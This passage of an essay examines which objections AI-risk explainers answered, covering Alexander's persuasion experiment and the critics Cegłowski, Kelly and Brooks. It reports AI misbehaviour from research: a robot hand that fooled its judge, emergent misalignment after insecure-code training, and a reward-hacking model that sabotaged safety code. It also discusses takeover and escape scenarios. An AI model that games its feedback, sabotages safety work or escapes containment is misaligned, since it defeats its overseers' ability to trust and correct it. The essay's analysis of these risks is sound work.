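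But having many goals doesn't make a machine safe if none of them protects people. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where keys were scarce, rewarding it only for opening chests with them. When they moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. The explainers expected machines to gather resources as a means to a final goal, but this agent seemed to have learned to value keys for their own sake. A much more capable machine that sought resources for their own sake might be harder to satisfy than one that needed them for a task.

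Pope and Yudkowsky also disagree about comparing machine learning training with evolution. Yudkowsky thinks gradient descent alone won't give machines the right goals, and he relies on the same comparison as Alexander's contraception example. Hubinger and colleagues use it too, but warn that it breaks down when examined closely. One reason for caution is that engineers can show a model thousands of examples of the behaviour they want, while evolution could only select whoever left more descendants.

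Another objection is that models trained on human data will pick up human norms. OpenAI suggested something like this in its post on the boat race. An agent that imitated people would finish the course, because almost everyone does, and a little human feedback might have stopped the circling. Later language models learned much more from people, first from enormous amounts of human writing and then from ratings of their answers. Someone who uses one every day may find it hard to believe that a future version would kill everyone to cure cancer.

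That is a good reason to doubt the crudest stories, but human writing includes the words of fraudsters and tyrants, and a model has to learn to predict those too. Human feedback is also a score, which a system can learn to raise without doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the person judging it think it had succeeded. That experiment dates from 2017, so Piper could have used it both to introduce the objection and to answer it.

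### Did the argument apply to any design?

The explainers' defenders can reply that the argument did not depend on a particular kind of software. Nobody knew in 2014 how people would build a superintelligence, so it made sense for Bostrom to look for dangers that many designs would share. If the pi machine tries to get more computers, it hardly matters whether somebody typed in its goal or it learned the goal during training. Piper quotes Omohundro saying that the harmful behaviour would come from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems", not from anything people had programmed in.

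This is probably much of the reason the explainers described programmed goals. A programmed goal is also easier for a newcomer to picture, and it can be explained in a sentence, while training takes several paragraphs. Alexander's research list suggests that MIRI also influenced him. Two of the four problems on the list concern what programs can prove about themselves, which was one of MIRI's main interests at the time and had little to do with neural networks.

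The defence shows what a machine would do if it pursued one open-ended goal above everything else, but not that people are likely to build such a machine. To argue for that, Urban and Alexander rely on how ordinary programs behave. Urban writes that "AI thinks like a computer, because that's what it is", and Alexander says that computers follow instructions exactly as written. These claims do depend on the machine's design, since a language model also runs on a computer but can misread a clear instruction or make good sense of a vague one.

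The explainers could have argued that people can test a machine only in a limited number of situations, and that many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in all of them. This argument would have applied both to trained systems and to programs too complicated for anyone to understand. It would also have made a weaker claim, that a machine's goal might be wrong rather than that it will be.

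### "Grown, Not Crafted"

By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares put training near the start of their case. The second chapter of their book is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and its online resources explain that AIs are unlike traditional handcrafted software. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they write that engineers who want an AI to do something new get "a mostly-working answer" that a simple program has stumbled upon by adjusting a hundred billion numbers. "Stumbled" is a slight exaggeration, because gradient descent calculates which way to move each number, but engineers don't choose what the numbers will mean.

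The Q and A to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also addresses questions that chatbot users might ask, such as whether AIs only predict the next word, whether they only repeat what people have said, and whether they will inevitably be cold and logical. Urban had suggested they would be, telling readers that a superintelligent Siri would become an "emotionless, alien bot".

If an AI's goal comes from training, the problem is an unknown goal rather than a badly worded one. This account describes modern AI much better than programmed goals do, but it doesn't by itself show that disaster is likely. People bred gentle dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But they could judge the dogs by their behavior, and no dog was clever enough to fake gentleness until it had power over people.

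Recent experiments give some idea of what models learn from training. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave alarming answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The researchers also trained a model on examples in which users asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That model didn't show the wider change, even though the code was just as insecure.

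Researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating would work. As it learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

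In both experiments, the models learned more than the researchers directly taught them, which supports the worry that people can't be sure what goals training will produce. But neither model behaved much like Turry. Each misbehaved only some of the time and in several unrelated ways, and the researchers prevented most of the misbehavior by changing what the training examples or instructions implied. Anyone predicting a machine like Turry from these results would have to explain why such scattered faults would turn into one lasting goal as models became more capable. The core texts didn't need to explain this, because their machines had a single goal from the start.

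## Did the lists match what readers and critics doubted?

Explainer writers mostly had to guess what their readers would doubt. In 2016 Alexander also tried to measure those doubts by giving four AI risk essays to readers of his blog and asking how far they accepted each step of the argument. Their answers and comments, along with the objections critics were publishing at the time, provide a check on the writers' guesses.

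### Alexander's experiment

About 3,000 people took part in the experiment reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, and the last digit of their birth date decided which essay they read.

| Last digit | Essay |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Tim Urban, "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence" |
| 2 or 3 | A draft of Alexander's own FAQ |
| 4 or 5 | Lyle Cantor, "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI" |
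| 6 or 7 | Michael Cohen, "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" |
| 8 or 9 | Sean Carroll, "Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation" |

Carroll's essay has nothing to do with AI risk and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were pretty sure who had written the essay they read. About 70% said they finished their essay, and another 22% said they read at least half.

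Alexander chose his main question in advance: "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 10. About half answered both before and after reading the essays. The rest answered only after, because he worried that people who had already given a number would stick to it or feel they were supposed to raise it. Both halves responded to the essays in the same way.

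Average concern rose by 0.5 points. The four AI essays all did significantly better than the placebo but didn't differ significantly from one another. When Alexander asked again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

He also asked about five separate claims:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
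| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 | +0.4 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 | +0.4 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 | +0.3 |

All the changes except the zero were statistically significant. The lowest scores were for human-level AI this century and for a jump to superintelligence within a year. Alexander calls these the weak links, though he notes that the argument doesn't strictly need either. He gave timing the most space in his FAQ, so he had guessed his readers' doubts about it fairly well. Most readers already thought it likely that a superintelligence could win a fight with humanity, so he had less reason to expect doubts about that.

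Someone can also find every step fairly plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose we treat the scores as probabilities, so that 5.7 means 57%. The chance that people invent human-level AI this century, that it becomes superintelligent within 30 years, that it turns hostile and that it wins would then be about 18% before reading (0.57 × 0.73 × 0.64 × 0.68) and about 21% after. The scores weren't really probabilities, but the calculation shows how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step is likely. The explainers answer doubts about one step at a time, and none of the core texts addresses the doubt that the argument has too many steps.

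### How much can the experiment show?

The participants were unusual. About 60% said they knew the debate over AI risk at least pretty well, 38% (about a thousand people) had a little familiarity with it, and only about 2% had never heard of it. Concern rose by 0.8 points among those with a little familiarity, which Alexander didn't think was very different from the average rise of 0.5. Nearly all the participants read his blog, so they were probably more patient than most people with long arguments about strange ideas.

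A commenter noted that participants could easily tell whether they had read an essay about AI risk, and might have raised their scores to be polite. Alexander replied that this was less obvious than it seemed, because he kept getting comments from people who didn't understand what their essay had to do with AI. But those people had presumably read the placebo essay. Participants who read an AI essay knew what it was meant to persuade them of, and a difference of half a point is small enough that politeness could explain a good part of it.

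The follow-up also lost respondents. According to a different commenter, 3,627 people answered the first survey but only 2,347 answered the second. Alexander says the average fell by about 0.2 points over the month, which leaves an effect of 0.3. If everyone who dropped out had gone back to their original level of concern, the lasting effect across the whole group would be about 0.2.

The questionnaire's design is the most serious limit on comparing the lists of objections. It covered only the steps in the proponents' argument, so it could record doubts only about those steps, and participants could not use it to say that unemployment or criminals mattered more. Four participants gave the maximum score to human-level AI this century, to hostility and to the AI's victory, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Their answers could not show why, though other commenters guessed that they thought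 experts had the problem under control or that nothing could be done.

The experiment also gives little sign that an essay's choice of objections to answer affects how persuasive it is. Cantor says his essay was about a fifth as long as the others and only slightly less persuasive. The title Alexander gives for Urban's essay is the title of its first part, which is mainly about the speed of progress. If participants read only that part, they didn't read about Turry or off switches, yet they were about as persuaded as everyone else. With roughly 700 people per essay, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage for one list of objections.

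### Was the paperclip objection a real one?

In the discussion of the results, Cantor explained that he had chosen his objections because he thought the orthogonality thesis was the main obstacle to persuading people. In his essay, he therefore describes a machine that turns the world into paperclips, then says readers are probably thinking that a machine clever enough to do this would realise that paperclips are a stupid use of the world's resources.

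One reader stopped there and wrote, "I'm not five years old; of course I don't think that". She had grown up on science fiction and took it for granted that an alien mind wouldn't think like a human one. She knew Cantor hadn't meant to insult her, but she still felt patronised. Cantor agreed that telling readers what they think was probably a habit worth breaking, although he suspected it worked well on people who really did think it.

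One such reader commented on Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, the post that asked for volunteers. After reading one of the essays, they found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine with such a goal intelligent. Cantor was therefore right about only one of the two readers. An FAQ handles this difference better than an essay because readers can skip questions they don't have. Several commenters liked Alexander's FAQ for this kind of reason, but its readers were somewhat underrepresented among the people whose concern rose by three points or more.

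Other readers had doubts that the essays hadn't settled. One asked how a machine that ran a paperclip factory would come to learn hacking and psychology. Another commenter answered that the point of a general intelligence is that it can research anything. The first reader then asked why anyone would teach a machine everything from metallurgy to nuclear physics and give it only one narrow job. This is a good objection to the paperclip story, because a machine taught that much would probably have many uses and more than one goal.

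A third commenter compared the machine to a chess player, who wants checkmate but spends most of the game strengthening their position. The comparison explains why a machine with a single goal might take an interest in politics and biology, but not why its owners would give it a single goal.

Misuse also came up. In *AI Persuasion Followup Survey*, Alexander asked participants to return, and one commenter ranked the dangers. A hostile great power with an AI came first, followed by smaller states, then an individual villain and, last "at a large distance", an AI that was itself hostile. All three core texts had set aside this commenter's main worry.

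The comments aren't a representative sample of readers' doubts. People who write comments like to argue, and most had just read an essay, so they were more likely to mention doubts they still had than ones it had resolved.

### Three critics

Published critics had more time to organise their objections. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 with the same title as Bostrom's book. The text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), sets out Bostrom's premises fairly, then gives eleven arguments against them and about as many against the culture around them. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who helped found Wired magazine, offered five "heresies" in an essay the next spring. Kelly (2017) thinks superhuman AI is a myth, though he puts its probability above zero and supports work on giving machines human values. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins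 of AI Predictions*, Rodney Brooks, who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, listed seven common errors.

The critics' lists overlap with the explainers'. Cegłowski thinks a complex mind would have complex motives, and that a paperclip machine would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the world. This is Cantor's "stupid goal" objection, which all three core texts answer in some form. Brooks expects no sudden surprise, because people would have adapted to merely annoying machines long before any evil superintelligence appeared. The explainers addressed this objection when discussing the speed of takeoff.

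One of Cegłowski's objections was even a premise of the FAQs. He says people can't build a secure webcam, so they can hardly expect to write flawless values into a machine that keeps rewriting itself. Alexander would have agreed. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) calls this a good reason not to try to write flawless values, and recommends giving early systems limited tasks and designing them to tolerate their makers' mistakes.

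Other objections on the critics' lists got little or no attention from Urban, Alexander or Piper. Four of them deserve a closer look.

### "Intelligence isn't a single quantity"

Kelly says intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He therefore thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects every design to involve trade-offs, so a machine that does everything won't do each thing as well as a specialised one.

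This objection contradicts Alexander's scales, which put rats, chimps and Einstein on one line. Readers of the essays raised it too, and one compared the argument to worrying about "Yeti risk". In that comparison, people who already feel sure what a yeti is worry about being attacked by one, while everyone else wants a definition first.

The best reply comes from *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on a blog at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The post points out that a centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit. These are separate skills, but every major league player is far better than the post's author at all of them, so it makes sense to call them better players. A machine could surpass people in the same way. A commenter objected that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but nobody has a comparable list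 for intelligence.

A machine wouldn't need to win on every skill, though. Squirrels have excellent memories for acorns, but people can still cut down their trees. The machine would need the skills that decide conflicts, and Cegłowski's talk quotes Bostrom's list of six, which includes strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Kelly's objection does more damage to the claim that the change will be sudden. The CITP post predicts that machines will overtake people gradually, one ability at a time, which would leave the machines with weaknesses that people could exploit.

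### "Experiments take time"

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He replies that nobody can cure cancer by thinking alone. Cells grow at their own speed, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so somebody still has to check them against reality.

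Brooks adds that new inventions spread slowly even when they work. In 2017 the US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers built in 1962 or earlier, and Brooks had seen factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990. One large manufacturer of factory controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years.

*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), an explainer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, contains a good example of thinkism. Torres calculates that a simulated human brain could earn a PhD in less than five minutes, while people take more than eight years on average. Eight years is about 4.2 million minutes, so the brain would have to think roughly a million times faster than a person. That might be enough for a degree that requires only thinking, such as philosophy. A biologist would still have to wait a week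 for cells that take a week to grow, and at that speed the week would feel like about 19,000 years.

MIRI replies to Cegłowski's closely related argument that a young AI would have to learn about the world at a human pace, as children do. In MIRI's example, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years handles 100,000 visits, about as many as Britain's National Health Service handles in 3.6 hours. A year contains about 2,400 such periods, so a program trained on a year of the service's records would have nearly 50,000 years of medical experience.

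This reply is strong where the experience already exists and has been recorded. But it doesn't make any event happen sooner, and a year of records can't show what a new drug does to people after ten years. Kelly's objection therefore counts heavily against Turry's sudden mastery of nanotechnology and Alexander's sped-up Einstein. It counts much less against a machine that breaks into computers or deceives people, since neither requires much new science. MIRI also notes that a program with an internet connection can hire people to do physical work.

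### "One genius can't do much alone"

Cegłowski argues that intelligence belongs more to whole civilisations than to single minds. He says Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to produce a microchip if they were left on a desert island. He names the argument after *Gilligan's Island*, an American comedy in which a brilliant professor makes a radio out of coconuts but can't get the castaways home.

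Alexander had come close to this objection. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, his sceptic says that one human among lions, with no materials for building anything, would be torn to pieces. Alexander answers that a superintelligence could use all of human civilisation. To show how much one mind can gain this way, he cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design on an internet forum.

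MIRI instead asks readers to picture an Einstein on every computer in a server farm, each sharing what it learns and copying itself whenever more hardware becomes available. This answers the point about numbers, since there would be a whole society of machines. But copies of one mind would share its blind spots, and a thousand copies of a chip designer on an island would still have no factory. For a while, at least, the machines would depend on mines, power stations and factories that people run. That would give people some leverage, which the stories of sudden extinction leave out.

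### "Why trust a clever argument?"

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine robed strangers at the door who argue brilliantly that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener who takes what he calls the inside view judges the arguments, while one who takes the outside view notices the robes and concludes that this is a cult, even if unable to say where the argument goes wrong. He thinks belief in superintelligence looks bad from outside because it involves a god, an approaching apocalypse, several kinds of immortality and requests for money.

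He supports this with an essay by Alexander himself. As a young man, Alexander read one crank's version of ancient history after another and found each convincing. Since they contradicted each other, he concluded that his feeling of being convinced was weak evidence. A newcomer who has just finished Urban's posts is in much the same position. The core texts list famous people who are worried in order to reassure such readers, but Cegłowski treats the billionaires on those lists as another warning sign.

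MIRI answers that most people who thought they could fly were wrong, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost their money. People had to look at the engineering to bet well. This is good advice for an engineer, but it is less helpful to most of the explainers' readers, who can't judge the technical arguments.

Brooks makes a related complaint, that some arguments about AI can't be evaluated. He imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who wouldn't understand it well enough to know its limits. Newton might expect it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks says that people who tell him he doesn't understand how powerful AI will be are likewise treating it as magic.

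MIRI had already dealt with this idea in an earlier exchange with another critic. *Davis on AI capability and motivation* says that an AI doesn't need to be magical to have a decisive advantage, because human intelligence is also limited and still gives people power over chimpanzees. MIRI (2017) makes the point more sharply in reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, who complained that proponents regard intelligence as a superpower. It says that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. These replies show that a large advantage is possible, but they don't justify passages such as Urban's on containment, where the machine escapes by a method that nobody can imagine and so nobody can check.

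### What do AI researchers doubt?

Most of Alexander's participants weren't AI researchers. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers about their views on AI risk. Interviews like these can reveal objections that a fixed list of questions would miss.

Severin Field surveyed AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Field found that many highly skilled machine learning experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and that those who knew least about them were also the least concerned.

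This might mean that people who learn the arguments come to accept them, or that people who find the arguments silly stop reading. Alexander found a similar pattern among his participants, with a correlation of 0.47 between how much they knew about the subject and how important they thought it was. He suspected that people studied it because they already thought it mattered. His experiment suggests that both explanations are partly right. Reading an essay raised concern by half a point, which is too little to explain the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

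Field also found two camps, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and gives a low p(doom), while the other sees it as an agent that people can't control and gives a high one. The second camp wrote the explainers, and most of the replies in them are about what an agent would do. Readers in the first camp would naturally ask who will use the tool and whose work it will replace, but the explainers left out these questions about misuse and jobs.

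Some of the critics' objections have lasted. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) thought that four of Brooks's seven errors were particularly relevant to the current excitement about AI. One is assuming that a machine that performs a task well has the wider competence of a person who can do it. As an example, Brooks said that a program able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee, but chatbots can now do both.

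The general public's priorities seem to differ from Urban's. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, so their concerns were closer to those of the commenter who feared hostile states.

### Why did the writers choose these objections?

The simplest explanation, that the writers all used Bostrom's book, has the best evidence. Urban and Alexander both credited him, and Cantor's essay has his name in its title. Urban had already answered every objection that Piper answered. But Piper relied on Bostrom much less than the other two, and she still answered eight of the nine objections that they both answered. None of the three used Bostrom's chapter on wages, so although his book gave them arguments, they still had to choose which ones to pass on.

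The writers may have included the objections that newcomers raised. Urban's list began as the doubts he had before he read anything about the subject, and at least one of Alexander's readers raised the objection that Cantor had expected. The low scores for timing also fit the space that Urban and Alexander gave it.

Kelly provides contrary evidence. He says the question he hears most often after his talks is whether AIs will become so much smarter than us that they take all our jobs and resources, and humans go extinct. His audiences were probably closer to newcomers than Alexander's readers were. They asked about jobs and extinction together, but the explainers answered only the part about extinction.

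The writers may have preferred objections they could easily answer. Cantor describes his method as stating a claim, answering the most common objection to it, and moving on to the next claim. Torres spends several paragraphs on whether a superintelligence would have to be evil or have feelings, which is easy to answer because a machine can do harm without either, as a bulldozer with a jammed throttle can. Torres answers the harder objection, that progress will be gradual, by saying that AIs can design better AIs, but then admits that no one really knows how likely an intelligence explosion is.

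Alexander did not choose only easy questions, since he includes some that he can answer only tentatively. Piper could have drawn on existing replies to the critics, because MIRI had answered Cegłowski point by point within three months of his talk, almost two years before her article appeared. She may not have had room, since her article was the shortest of the three.

The same pattern could also appear without anyone avoiding hard questions. A writer who finds an objection decisive doesn't write an explainer about the danger of AI, and may write an essay like Kelly's instead. The explainers would therefore contain mostly objections that their writers believed they could answer. Critics select arguments in a similar way. Brooks answers people who tell him he doesn't understand how powerful AI will be, but he doesn't discuss Omohundro's argument that machines with very different goals would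 all try to stay switched on.
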